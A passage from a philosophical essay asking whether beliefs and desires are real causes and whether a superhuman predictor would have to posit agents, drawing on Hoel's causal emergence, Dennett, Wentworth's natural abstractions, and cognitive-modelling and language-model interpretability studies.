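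The division is still useful because a low score shows that a description contains distinctions that make little or no difference. The detailed description distinguishes four states, but what happens next depends only on whether the system is in state 4. This is close to what Yablo means when he says that a cause is not proportional. Hoel's new theory can be seen as a way of measuring proportionality.

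However, the gain depends on how finely you describe the bottom level. If you replaced states 1, 2 and 3 with seven states that also move at random among themselves, the detailed description's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. The coarse description would then seem to contribute more, although A and B had not changed. A psychologist who compared beliefs with atoms would find a larger contribution than one who compared them with neurons.

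A coarse description gains nothing if the detailed description is deterministic and no two of its states lead to the same next state, because the detailed description's score is then already 1. The laws of classical mechanics have both features for an isolated system. Hoel replies that in principle this could be true only of a closed model of the whole universe, which nobody could intervene on from outside. Models in biology and psychology always leave something out. This is a fair defence of his measure as a tool for those sciences, but it means that the noise coarse descriptions overcome may come from what a model omits, not from anything missing in physics.

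### Whether anyone has measured beliefs and desires

Nobody seems to have calculated effective information, or the new score, for beliefs and desires, though researchers have applied the theory to cellular automata, gene networks and protein networks. The review *Emergence* (2025) reports that a comparison of protein networks from more than 1,800 species generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. In *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat finding causal emergence in real data as a separate problem from defining it, and say that finding it requires machine learning.

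Work on brain scans is probably the closest anyone has come to studying beliefs in this way. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) presents a method for finding coarse descriptions with high effective information in data, and Hoel cites it as an application to brain imaging. But a coarse description of brain activity need not correspond to anything a person believes or wants. In *Now published*, Hoel suggests that people have free will only if their psychological states contribute more to their behaviour than lower levels do. He says one could "possibly" design experiments to check this.

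Such an experiment would be very difficult. Researchers would have to know how each state of a brain leads to the next, preferably by setting the states and not just observing them. They also could not try every way of grouping the states, because there are 15 ways to group four states, 4,140 ways to group eight and about 52 trillion ways to group twenty.

They would also have to know which brain states go with which beliefs, and philosophers disagree about this. Dennett's two interpreters, Brown and Jones, might group Ella's brain states differently. If Millikan is right that content depends on history, two people in the same brain state could have different beliefs, so no grouping of brain states would correspond exactly to beliefs.

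The toy examples still help realists about agents by weakening the argument that beliefs can't cause actions because brains are made of physical parts. A coarse state can make a difference even when it consists entirely of detailed ones. But this is equally true of the temperature of a gas, and nobody would say that the four-state system wants to stay in B, so a high score isn't evidence that something is an agent.

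Even if beliefs scored well, neuroscientists might find another grouping of brain states that scored higher, which is roughly what Churchland expects. If beliefs scored higher than any rival, this would support Dennett's claim that they are real patterns with causal powers. It would support Fodor less, because the brain states in a high-scoring group need not share anything like a sentence.

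## Whether a superhuman predictor would have to posit agents

Someone who could calculate the path of every particle in Anna's body could predict whether she will take her umbrella without mentioning her belief that it will rain, even if that belief makes the difference to whether she takes it. Robert Nozick, objecting to Dennett, imagined Martians who predict us in this way. They see the brokers trading on Wall Street as clouds of subatomic particles, and can work out days in advance what ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average. Since they never treat us as having beliefs or desires, it might seem that we are believers only to less clever observers.

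### Dennett's answers

In "True Believers", Dennett imagines the Martians watching a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But the market would have reacted in the same way if he had dialled with a different finger, or if somebody else had placed the order. Dennett compares this to a spark plug. Anyone who doesn't realise that many different devices would work in the same socket has not understood the engine. If the Martians don't see which changes would make no difference to the market, he says, they have missed a real pattern.

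The Martians could calculate what would have happened under any particular change. But the movements that would count as placing the order have so little in common physically that the Martians would need the concept of an order to say what unites them. Dennett is therefore right that there is something for them to miss, although they could miss it and still predict everything that actually happens.

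The example also shows more about orders to buy shares than about beliefs, since a computer program could have placed the same order. Dennett's "Free Lunch" sign is a better example of a pattern that depends on beliefs.

Dennett's next answer is a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone in her kitchen. From what she says, her caller is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. To be certain, the Martian would need to know about everything within about a billion kilometres, including Jupiter, because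 light from that far away could arrive within the hour.

Dennett thinks the human's success would look like magic to the Martian, who wouldn't understand how the human knew that the man who got out of the car to buy wine would get back in. An audience member in Oxford objected that the Martian could also have predicted the human's prediction, since the human consists of particles too. Dennett replied that the Martian would still be baffled that the prediction came true, given how little information the human had.

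The predictor could resolve his bafflement by calculating what would have happened if the junction had been closed or the first shop had run out of wine. He would find that the car usually still arrives with a bottle in it. The human relied on this regularity, and the easiest way to state it is that the man is trying to bring home some wine. The contest is good evidence that this description saves an enormous amount of calculation, but that is no advantage to a predictor who can calculate without effort.

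Dennett points out a flaw in his own story. The Martian is betting against the human, so he must already think that the human has beliefs and wants to win. Dennett argues that beings who observe, theorise, predict and communicate must see themselves, and anyone they hope to learn from, as agents. So the Martians must have the concept of an agent. But it doesn't follow that they need it to predict us, and Dennett allows that they might fail to recognise us as agents. The argument also doesn't apply to every predictor. A weather-forecasting program has no view of itself, and a machine that forecast people in the same way wouldn't need one either.

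### Needing agents, saving work and containing agents

There are at least three things one could claim about a machine that predicts people much better than we do:

- It could not predict them without concepts of agents.
- It would find them cheaper to predict with such concepts than without.
- It would contain such concepts in a form that someone else could find.

Nozick's Martians are a counterexample to the claim that a predictor would need to posit agents, but only because he gave them unlimited knowledge and computing power, which nothing inside the world has. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, explains why in an interview with Daniel Filan, *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Each time billiard balls collide, any error in your estimate of their positions and motions roughly doubles. An error of a nanometre grows larger than a ball after about 26 collisions,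 and measuring a thousand times more precisely would let you predict only about ten more. Nor can a person or a computer store the state of everything around them, because they contain far fewer atoms than the rest of the universe.

A real predictor therefore has to use a description that leaves out most of the detail. It needs to posit agents only if no description without them would predict people as well with the resources it has. The stockbroker and phone call examples suggest that describing people as agents predicts them well with very few resources, but they don't show that no other description would need fewer. Both examples compare agents with particles, while the serious competitors are statistical models of behaviour and whatever categories neuroscientists come up with.

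Even a predictor that modeled agents to save computation might not represent them in a form that anyone could find. Wentworth points out that a system can encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and still do its job perfectly, though everything in between looks like noise. He thinks if trained or evolved systems have readable concepts, it must be partly because they had to keep working when their data or their own settings changed slightly.

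There is some evidence that different systems develop similar concepts. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes a recent proposal that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. Two suggested reasons are that training favours simple solutions and that the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer ways of representing the world will work. But networks could develop similar concepts without developing ours, and similar representations of cats and trees would not show that they represent desires similarly.

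### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is meant to explain when such agreement should occur. He claims that many kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same abstractions, meaning summaries that leave out detail, because of how the world is structured, and that people mostly use these abstractions too. He also thinks these abstractions mostly consist of information that still matters far from its source. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but little about it affects the rest of the gearbox except how fast it turns.

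He supports this with the way children learn words. A million black or white dots can form 2^1,000,000 different pictures. A child who considered every way of sorting these into apples and non-apples would need to see about that many examples to learn the word "apple". Real children need one or two, so they must already have a good idea of which things are likely to have names.

Wentworth thinks an agent is an abstraction as well. There is no line in physics between an agent and its surroundings, but it is often useful to draw one. If his hypothesis is true and agents are among the natural abstractions, a superhuman predictor would probably have a concept of them.

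*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when two observers' concepts must match. It starts from Quine's problem that two models can make identical predictions using completely different concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob make all the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, or latent. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

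The mediation condition is that Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Once you know Λ, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The redundancy condition is that you could work out Λ from either part alone. In terms of entropy, this means that

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

For example, the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed container comes very close to meeting both conditions for two well-separated regions of the gas. You can find the temperature by measuring either region, and once you know it, the exact positions of the molecules in one region give you almost no information about those in the other.

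The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that meets the mediation condition. Under that condition, Bob's latent must contain any information the two parts share. Each part is enough to determine Alice's latent, so Bob's latent must be enough too.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob can also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

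The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. If mediation and redundancy each fail by a few hundredths of a bit, knowing Bob's latent leaves only a little uncertainty about Alice's. But many pairs of things have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

### One woman's goal over two weeks

Wentworth and Lorell use examples such as gases and dice, but we can test a person's goal in the same way. Suppose observers initially think a woman is equally likely to be saving for a house or not. Whenever she could either spend some money or put it aside, she puts it aside 80 per cent of the time if she is saving for a house and 20 per cent if she isn't. Let X₁ be what she does in one week and X₂ what she does in the next. Suppose also that only her goal connects the two weeks, so the mediation condition holds exactly.

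Whether the redundancy condition holds depends on how often she gets to choose. Her goal carries 1 bit of information, and the table shows how much of that bit an observer would still lack, on average, after watching her for one week.

| Choices in the week | Uncertainty left about her goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits |
| 5 | 0.24 bits |
| 11 | 0.05 bits |

The uncertainty Bob's latent could leave about Alice's is at most the sum of the errors for the two weeks. With eleven choices a week, that sum is about 0.1 bits, so any observer who fully explained the connection between the weeks would have a latent that almost settles whether she is saving for a house. With one choice a week, the sum is 1.44 bits, more than the observers' initial uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

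Goals that people act on all the time are therefore much better candidates for natural latents than wishes they rarely act on. Ella's intention to kill herself, which Dennett's two interpreters disagreed about, might have shown up in very little of what she did. If so, the theorem gives no reason to expect observers to agree about it.

The mediation condition is harder to meet in real life, because a person's weeks have far more in common than one goal. If the woman always pays in cash, you can predict from one week how she will pay in the next, whatever she is saving for. If observers initially thought cash and cards equally likely, mediation would fail by one bit. We could fix this by adding her way of paying to the latent, along with her belief that the bank is unsafe, her fear of debt and so on. But each of these has to be visible in both weeks, or redundancy will fail instead. A natural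 latent for a person, if there is one, would probably be a bundle of lasting goals, beliefs and habits, which fits the view that interpreters have to attribute beliefs and desires together.

The theorem also doesn't specify what form the other observer's concept takes. A Martian who recorded every particle in the woman's first week would be using X₁ as his latent, so her goal would be a function of his records. But the theorem doesn't limit how complicated that function is, and an encrypted record of her goal would also pass the test. So the Martian could have all the information needed to work out her goal without having anything we would recognise as a concept of it.

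The theorem also doesn't show that the latent is a goal. Over these two weeks, "she wants a house" and "she tends to put money aside" could carry the same information, so each would be a function of the other. They would differ if she inherited a house, because someone who wanted one could then stop saving. A predictor has to account for situations outside the two weeks to choose between them, and even then, different goals can produce the same behaviour.

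Wentworth and Lorell also expect predictors that can pass on only a little information to use natural latents often, because a natural latent is the smallest latent that meets the mediation condition. In the example, one bit about the woman's goal would replace an eleven-bit record of her choices. Their expectation is sensible, but they offer it as an intuition and do not prove it.

### Whether one level of description is best

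Wentworth and another AI safety researcher, Charlie Steiner, have argued online about whether there is a single natural way to describe people as agents. They began with the bacterium *E. coli*. As Wentworth tells Filan, it keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists talk about what it knows and wants, but their detailed models are equations that have no terms for knowledge or wants. Steiner sided with Dennett and denied that *E. coli* has a single correct set of wants. He thinks we ascribe wants to it for convenience, and that different ways of doing so may have different advantages.

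Wentworth replied that some levels of description are special because they are self-contained. His example was the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If we divide a fluid into small cells, we can predict the density and momentum in each cell from those in the neighbouring cells, plus some general facts about the fluid. If we also tried to track how lopsided the spread of molecular speeds was in each cell, we would need more statistics to predict that. If we ignored the density in some of the cells, we would have to track many possible flows. So there is a reason to track these quantities rather than slightly more or fewer.

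Steiner thought that several descriptions of a person would predict surprisingly well. One might cover only the person, another the person and their phone, and others might be slightly more or less detailed. He didn't think we should just choose whichever predicted best. Wentworth answered that requiring a description to be self-contained would rule out most of the competitors. He expected one natural level at which we describe human beings as agents with wants, and few others close to it.

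His own work on financial markets shows how this could rule out treating a market as a single agent. Suppose the traders in a market start with 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google between them, and end up with 150 of each. They may then be willing to swap one Apple share for one Google share, or two for one, depending on which trades got them there, because some trades leave more of the wealth with people who like Apple. We therefore can't predict what the market will accept from its total holdings alone, so a description of it as a single agent with fixed preferences isn't self-contained.

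Descriptions of people have the same problem to some extent. What a man believes and wants tomorrow depends on what he believes, wants and observes today, but also on whether he sleeps, gets drunk or has a stroke. A description using beliefs and desires is more self-contained than one that leaves out the beliefs, but much less so than Navier–Stokes. To take Steiner's example of the phone, if a woman looks up every train time on it, we may predict her journeys better by treating the phone as part of what knows the timetable, but we would have to stop when its battery ran out. Requiring a description to be self-contained probably excludes many competitors, as Wentworth says, but he has not shown that it leaves only one.

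In *The AI is the model*, Steiner adds that describing an agent takes more concepts than it seems to. To represent that Charlie wants to go to the gym, a machine that models the world as atoms needs concepts of going and of a gym as well as a concept of Charlie. Steiner says that "abstraction is contagious". He compares the world as a person understands it with the world of a tick, which contains little more than things to climb and warm animals with a certain smell. A predictor that posited agents would need some version of each agent's world.

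This takes real work, but the predictor would have to do much of it only once. Once it had learned what gyms, money and trains are, it could use the same concepts for billions of people. Positing agents may therefore be well worth the work for predicting a city, even if it isn't for predicting one man's trip to the gym.

### Observers with other senses and interests

Which summaries are useful also depends on the observer. Temperature and pressure are good summaries of a gas for anyone who can measure it only roughly. Even someone who wants to predict where one particular molecule will be in an hour can do little better than use them, because collisions will have made any ordinary measurement of the molecule useless. But they would be a poor summary for a being who could measure every molecule with almost perfect precision.

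Wentworth accepts that abstractions depend in this way on what an observer can measure. He expects intelligent observers to become more alike over time, since they can build instruments to detect what their senses miss and can learn new concepts when they need them. The hypothesis is therefore about observers with limits, and it gives no reason to think Nozick's Martians would see us as agents.

How we group things also depends on what we care about. Whales go with fish if you care about body shape, and with mammals if you care about genes or metabolism. Wentworth sees no problem with this, because both groupings are natural and a whale can be near the edge of one while belonging to the other. By the same reasoning, a predictor might have a natural concept of an agent and also several other natural ways of grouping what people do.

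The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is more doubtful that a powerful AI would share our concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gives him a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he wouldn't be surprised to find a concept of electrons in such an AI. He expected less agreement on concepts about action, and least on concepts that depend on the thinker's inner workings. For instance, people call an argument easy to understand partly because it takes them little effort, and an AI might have nothing like effort.

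Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, answered that anything trying to predict people has to model their inner workings, whatever its own are like. He thinks people are enough like agents that modelling them as pursuing goals is efficient. Someone objected that what people pursue is often very different from what they say they value. Bushnaq replied that a good predictor would track both, because people's ideas about their own values also affect what they do. He compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier if you know the right answer.

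Bushnaq's reply seems right about what a predictor would find useful. Yudkowsky's worry is more convincing about what the AI itself wants, since an AI could predict our desires accurately and still have very different ones.

Wentworth has put the chance that his hypothesis is true, and that things people value, such as trees and windows, are natural abstractions, at 85 per cent or more. He is less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ so much between cultures. The redundancy condition helps to explain why those differences matter. Any fair-sized group of trees of one species will give you nearly the same estimate of the typical genome for that species, but two villages on opposite sides of the world might give you different estimates of what human beings value.

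## How well models without beliefs and desires predict people

Bushnaq's claim that it is efficient to model people as pursuing goals is partly empirical, and researchers have built several kinds of predictor that bear on it. Some assume that people act on beliefs and goals. Others are neural networks, whose designers adjust a large set of numbers until the output matches what people did, without assuming this. If these networks predicted people much better, that would support Churchland, who expects a better theory of people to leave beliefs out. But a network might learn something like beliefs and desires even if nobody built them in.

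### Working back from actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer works out how an agent would probably act if it had a certain goal, does the same for other goals, and asks which goal best explains what the agent did. By Bayes' theorem,

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment),

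where ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent usually takes an efficient route, but it makes mistakes in the way that Boltzmann rationality describes.

Suppose an alien has to get past a wall with a gap in it to reach either A or B. If it wants A, going round the wall is as quick as going through the gap, so it will go round half the time. If it wants B, going round takes two extra steps, and with β at 1 it will go round about 12 per cent of the time. An observer who thought the alien equally likely to want A or B, and then saw it go round, should give A a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.12), or about 81 per cent.

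The human observers in the experiments reasoned in much the same way. Sixteen people watched dots, which the experimenters described as intelligent aliens, move through mazes with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was. The best model assumed that an alien could occasionally change its goal, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the people's average ratings (the maximum is 1). But a simple rule that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards correlated at 0.96.

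The simple rule failed in a later experiment, in which people saw an alien make several journeys and predicted its route from a new starting point. If the alien had repeatedly detoured through the same spot, they expected it to do so again. A model that allowed for a stop on the way scored 0.96, and an extended version of the simple rule scored 0.54. Reasoning about goals was most useful when people had to apply what they had seen to a new situation.

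Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added beliefs. In one scene, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. In a second experiment, people could not see the food carts and had to infer their locations from someone's route. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements.

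| Model | What he wanted | What he believed | Where the unseen carts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and the effort of walking | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes he already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Rules about movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The rules about movement matched people's judgements about beliefs almost as well as the full model did, but the researchers had to fit ten numbers to people's ratings to get this result, and another 48 for the second experiment. They also left out five of their 78 original scenes because no rational agent would have behaved as the agents in those scenes did, so the figures for the first experiment don't cover cases where assuming rationality would have been a mistake.

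These studies predict the judgements people make when interpreting someone else. The dots had no goals, since the experimenters chose their routes. The results support Dennett's account of how people interpret one another, but they don't show that the interpretations are right.

Checking that requires knowing what someone was trying to do. Fitch and Kvam (2026), in *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives*, told people steering a ship on a screen to attack another ship, avoid it, or stay close without touching it. They then showed clips of the most successful players to 281 viewers, who guessed each player's goal. Neural networks given estimates from a model of the players' motives, such as how far away a player preferred to stay, guessed better than the viewers. The networks did best when they also received plain summaries of the players' movements, so the motive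 estimates helped but left out some useful information.

### Choosing between gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected people's choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities.

Expected utility theory values a gamble by multiplying how much the person wants each payoff, u(x), by its probability, p, and adding the results. Prospect theory replaces p with a weight π(p), since people may treat a small chance as larger than it is. Economists usually choose formulas for u and π in advance, but Peterson and colleagues used neural networks to find the curves that fitted best. They also trained a network without this structure, which could use the numbers describing both gambles in any way. They tested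 the models on about 1,000 problems not used in training.

| Model | Problems where it picked the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned u | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, with learned u and π | 82.33% |
| Mixture of two utility and two weighting functions | 84.15% |
| Network with no such structure | 84.81% |

Dropping the structure of expected utility therefore produced about 34 more correct predictions per thousand. The mixture achieved about four-fifths of that gain by using different curves for different problems. For example, one of its utility functions counts losses more heavily than gains.

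Human-devised theories predicted better than the networks when there was only as much data as earlier studies had collected. One would expect this if wants and probabilities are a short description that captures most of the pattern. Greater accuracy requires a more complicated description and many more examples to learn it from. The two approaches are related much as Jones's and Brown's ways of betting on the dots are.

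The best models count against a simple version of the intentional stance, because how much people seem to want a payoff depends on what the other gamble offers. Predicting from the stance was also easy in one respect, because the problems stated the probabilities and a predictor hardly had to work out what anyone believed.

Some of the patterns the networks learned may have come from carelessness. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* found that when one gamble was clearly better, people in this online dataset chose between the two more evenly than expected, perhaps because their decisions were noisier than those of people in a laboratory. For some of these cases, the mixture uses no utilities, only a fixed probability that people will choose the worse gamble. This is a sensible way to predict the choices of inattentive people, but we learn little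 from it about what people want when they are paying attention.

### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) expanded from one kind of problem to 160 experiments on subjects such as memory, learning and decision-making. They described the experiments and more than ten million choices by 60,092 participants in ordinary English, then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They called the resulting model Centaur.

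Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments for which there was such a model. Each model's error is the average of −log P, where P is the probability it assigned to what the person did. Centaur's error was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models and 0.58 for Llama before the extra training. These errors are roughly equivalent to assigning each actual choice a probability of 64, 57 and 56 per cent, respectively.

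Centaur also did well on experiments that differed from those in its training data. In one, people chose among three options with unknown rewards, while the most similar training experiments had offered two. Centaur's error was 0.42, while the specialised model's was 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 from guessing.

Many of the specialised models represent what people value and expect, so Centaur's success is evidence that one can predict people better than these simple models of beliefs and desires do. It is weaker evidence that one can predict people without using beliefs and desires, because Centaur's input includes an English description of each experiment, which may mention that the participants are looking for treasure. Llama had also learned from human writing what people looking for treasure tend to do.

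Centaur isn't a short description of people's choices either. At four bits for each of its 70 billion numbers, Llama takes 280 billion bits, whereas a plain list of the choices would take perhaps a few tens of millions. Someone who already had Llama could avoid most of those bits by retraining it as the choices came in, but they would be relying on everything Llama had learned from human writing.

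Critics have also questioned how well Centaur imitates people. In most of its tests, it was given a person's real earlier choices and predicted the next one. This can be much easier than behaving like a person. If people repeat their last choice 80 per cent of the time, a program that always predicts a repetition will be right 80 per cent of the time, but if it has to generate a whole series of choices itself, it will repeat the first one every time.

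*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts people's behaviour well on tasks from its training but has trouble producing humanlike behaviour on them. It did worse than a specialised model at both predicting and producing behaviour on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to discover a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur too often kept using the old rule after it changed or abandoned a rule that still worked.

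The evidence conflicts on whether Centaur behaves like people in the horizon task, in which people have more reason to try an unfamiliar option when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, when run on its own previous choices, explored about as much as people did and earned a similar score. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* reports that Centaur failed to reproduce the effect the task was designed to measure.

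Another criticism, from *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), is that matching people's behaviour doesn't show that a model works as their minds do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly stresses the limits of prediction as explanation. This is a good objection to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, and Fodor would agree with it. It matters less to Dennett, who never claimed that successful prediction reveals the mechanism.

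### Predicting chess moves

Chess allows a similar comparison without language. One can apply Dennett's method for predicting chess computers to human players by using a strong engine to find the best move and predicting that they will play it.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that learn from people's games which move a player of a certain strength is likely to make. The networks cover ratings from 1100 to 1900 and don't look ahead at possible continuations. At its best, each picks the person's actual move more than half the time. In almost every comparison, they predict people better than any tested version of Leela, a strong engine with a similar design that was built to win. Maia's advantage is about as large for obvious moves as for less obvious ones, and it also predicts blunders better.

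So assuming that people play the best move is not the best way to predict them. But a sensible interpreter would assume that a weak player wants to win, sees only a few moves ahead and overlooks some threats. A fairer test would compare Maia with a model of a player with that goal and those limitations.

Researchers have made a similar comparison for four-in-a-row, a simpler game that still requires planning. A model of limited planning already described people's moves well. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trained networks on very many moves to estimate how well any model could predict them, and so how much the planning model was missing. A fitted network can thus help improve a goal-based explanation instead of replacing it.

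Some later chess models include parts of the thinking that Maia leaves out. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) adds some looking ahead, and also models how long people think and when they resign. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) criticises Maia for not modelling the thought behind a move, and claims a 25 per cent improvement in prediction. *Maia-2* (2024), by contrast, mainly replaces Maia's separate networks with one for all skill levels.

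### Looking for beliefs inside the models

A network may contain something like a belief or a goal even if its designers never mentioned one. Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues built an early system to study this in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). It was trained to predict how artificial agents would move around small grid worlds. One network summarised how an agent had behaved before, another summarised what it was doing now, and a third made the prediction. The system learned that an agent might still head for an object's old location if it had not seen the object move, much as if the system had attributed a false belief to the agent. But the designers had already separated lasting traits from passing states, and the agents were programs that pursued rewards, so the system was likely to find something like goals.

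Peterson and colleagues' unstructured network shows a hint of the same thing. When they examined its internal activity, they found that the problems for which the mixture used its loss-averse utility function tended to cluster together. The network had apparently learned to sort problems in a similar way without any built-in notion of utility. This is only suggestive, because grouping similar problems does not amount to having a desire.

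Researchers have studied language models more closely, usually with stories about false beliefs. In a typical story, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A reader knows the ball is in the box but should expect Sally to look in the basket.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), by Zhu and colleagues, tested two fairly small models with such stories, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. Probes trained on the activity of some parts of the models could identify both what the character believed and what the reader believed.

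A probe can find information that a model never uses. Zhu and colleagues therefore altered the models' activity along the directions the probes had found, which changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect carried over to tasks the probes had not been trained on. This makes it less likely that the probes had merely picked up a peculiarity of the original stories.

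*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), by Prakash and colleagues, proposes a mechanism by which language models track what characters believe. Suppose a story says that Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model gives each character, object and drink an internal label for its order of appearance, and stores the labels for Bob, the bottle and the beer together. When asked what Bob thinks is in the bottle, the model uses the labels for Bob and the bottle to find the label for beer, then uses that label to retrieve the word. If the story says that Bob can see Carla, a further label lets the model add what she did to what Bob believes. Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying the model's internal activity from one story into the model while it processes another, and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

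Much of this mechanism would be just as useful for tracking facts other than beliefs, such as who owns which hat. The label for who can see whom is closer to a concept of belief, because it connects a character's beliefs to what the character could have observed.

These representations are also less reliable than a person's grasp of the same stories. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's representation of what is true in a story is fairly stable, but its representation of what a character believes can shift when irrelevant wording changes. Small changes to the tests can also make models give wrong answers, and a model that correctly states what someone believes doesn't always act accordingly.

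### Models that learn from human text

Even if a language model represented Sally's belief with perfect reliability, this would be weak evidence that predicting people well requires the concept of belief. Language models learn by predicting human writing, which is full of people who want, think and suspect things. A model that continues "Anna took her umbrella because she thought" has to represent what Anna thinks, whether or not this is the best way to predict real people. A model that learned to continue horoscopes would have to represent who is a Libra, and finding that representation inside it would be no evidence for astrology.

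The same problem affects Centaur. Avoiding it would require a network that had learned to predict people without human text, labels for their goals, or parts set aside for beliefs or desires. Researchers could then look for internal variables that stay the same when someone pursues the same goal by different movements. They would also have to change such a variable and check whether the network then predicted what a person with a different goal would do, including in new situations. As a control, they could run the same search on a network that predicts leaves in the wind, to check that their method doesn't find goals everywhere.

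Maia meets some of these conditions, since it learns from human moves rather than human writing. But chess is a poor place to look for a representation of desires, because almost all players want to win and a network can predict their moves without a variable for that goal. It would be more useful to look for a representation of a player's plan, or of a threat she has failed to notice.

Fitch and Kvam's game would be a better test of goals because its players are people whose goals vary and are known to the experimenters. The existing networks learned to name those goals, but one could train a new network only to predict a ship's next movement, then check whether it distinguished attackers from inspectors. The experiment would probably need more data, since the 79 players each completed 90 ten-second rounds, or about 20 hours of play in total.

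A test for beliefs would need another change, such as hiding the other ship behind a cloud so that the player could be wrong about where it was. If networks with very different designs all developed a variable that tracked where the player thought the ship was, that would be good evidence for Wentworth's view that many kinds of predictor would develop such concepts. A failure to find such a variable would be harder to interpret, because it could exist in a form that researchers can't read.

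## Language models as a test of the rival views

A language model that keeps track of what Sally believes about a ball may or may not have beliefs of its own. People who use these models often talk as if the models have beliefs. A programmer may say that Gemini, Google's language model, thinks he is using one tool when he is using another, so he should point this out in his next message. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give this example in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* and remark that such attributions take no effort and often yield valuable predictions. For Dennett, enough successful predictions would make Gemini a believer. Fodor's answer would depend on what is going on inside it, Millikan's on what its training selected for, and Brandom's on whether anyone can hold it to what it says.

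### A Valentine's Day party

The best case for interpretivists is language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and let it make plans. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss agents that Park and colleagues put in a simulated town called Smallville in 2023. Each agent has a file in English that initially describes its job, relationships and goals. As the agent moves around, the program adds what the agent observes to the file. The language model GPT-3.5 picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day.

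One agent's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do there and used their answers. These conversations have little in common apart from the party, so attributing this goal to the agent meets Bennett's unity condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable interpretivist theory implies that such agents have beliefs and desires. A philosopher who thinks that belief partly consists in conscious experience could count them as borderline believers at most.

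The agents also fit Fodor's theory more literally than people do, because anyone who opens the file can point to the sentence that is the desire for a party. Deleting that sentence would presumably change the agent's plans, so the desire affects what it does. But the sentence has no effect until GPT-3.5 processes it. Fodor wanted sentences in the head to explain understanding, and these sentences need a reader that already understands English, so he would have to look for the explanation inside the network.

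In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) thinks Dennett's definition makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't make them able to. On his account, an agent has free will if it has alternatives to choose from and its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. He argues that AI systems could meet these conditions, but doesn't try to settle whether any current one does.

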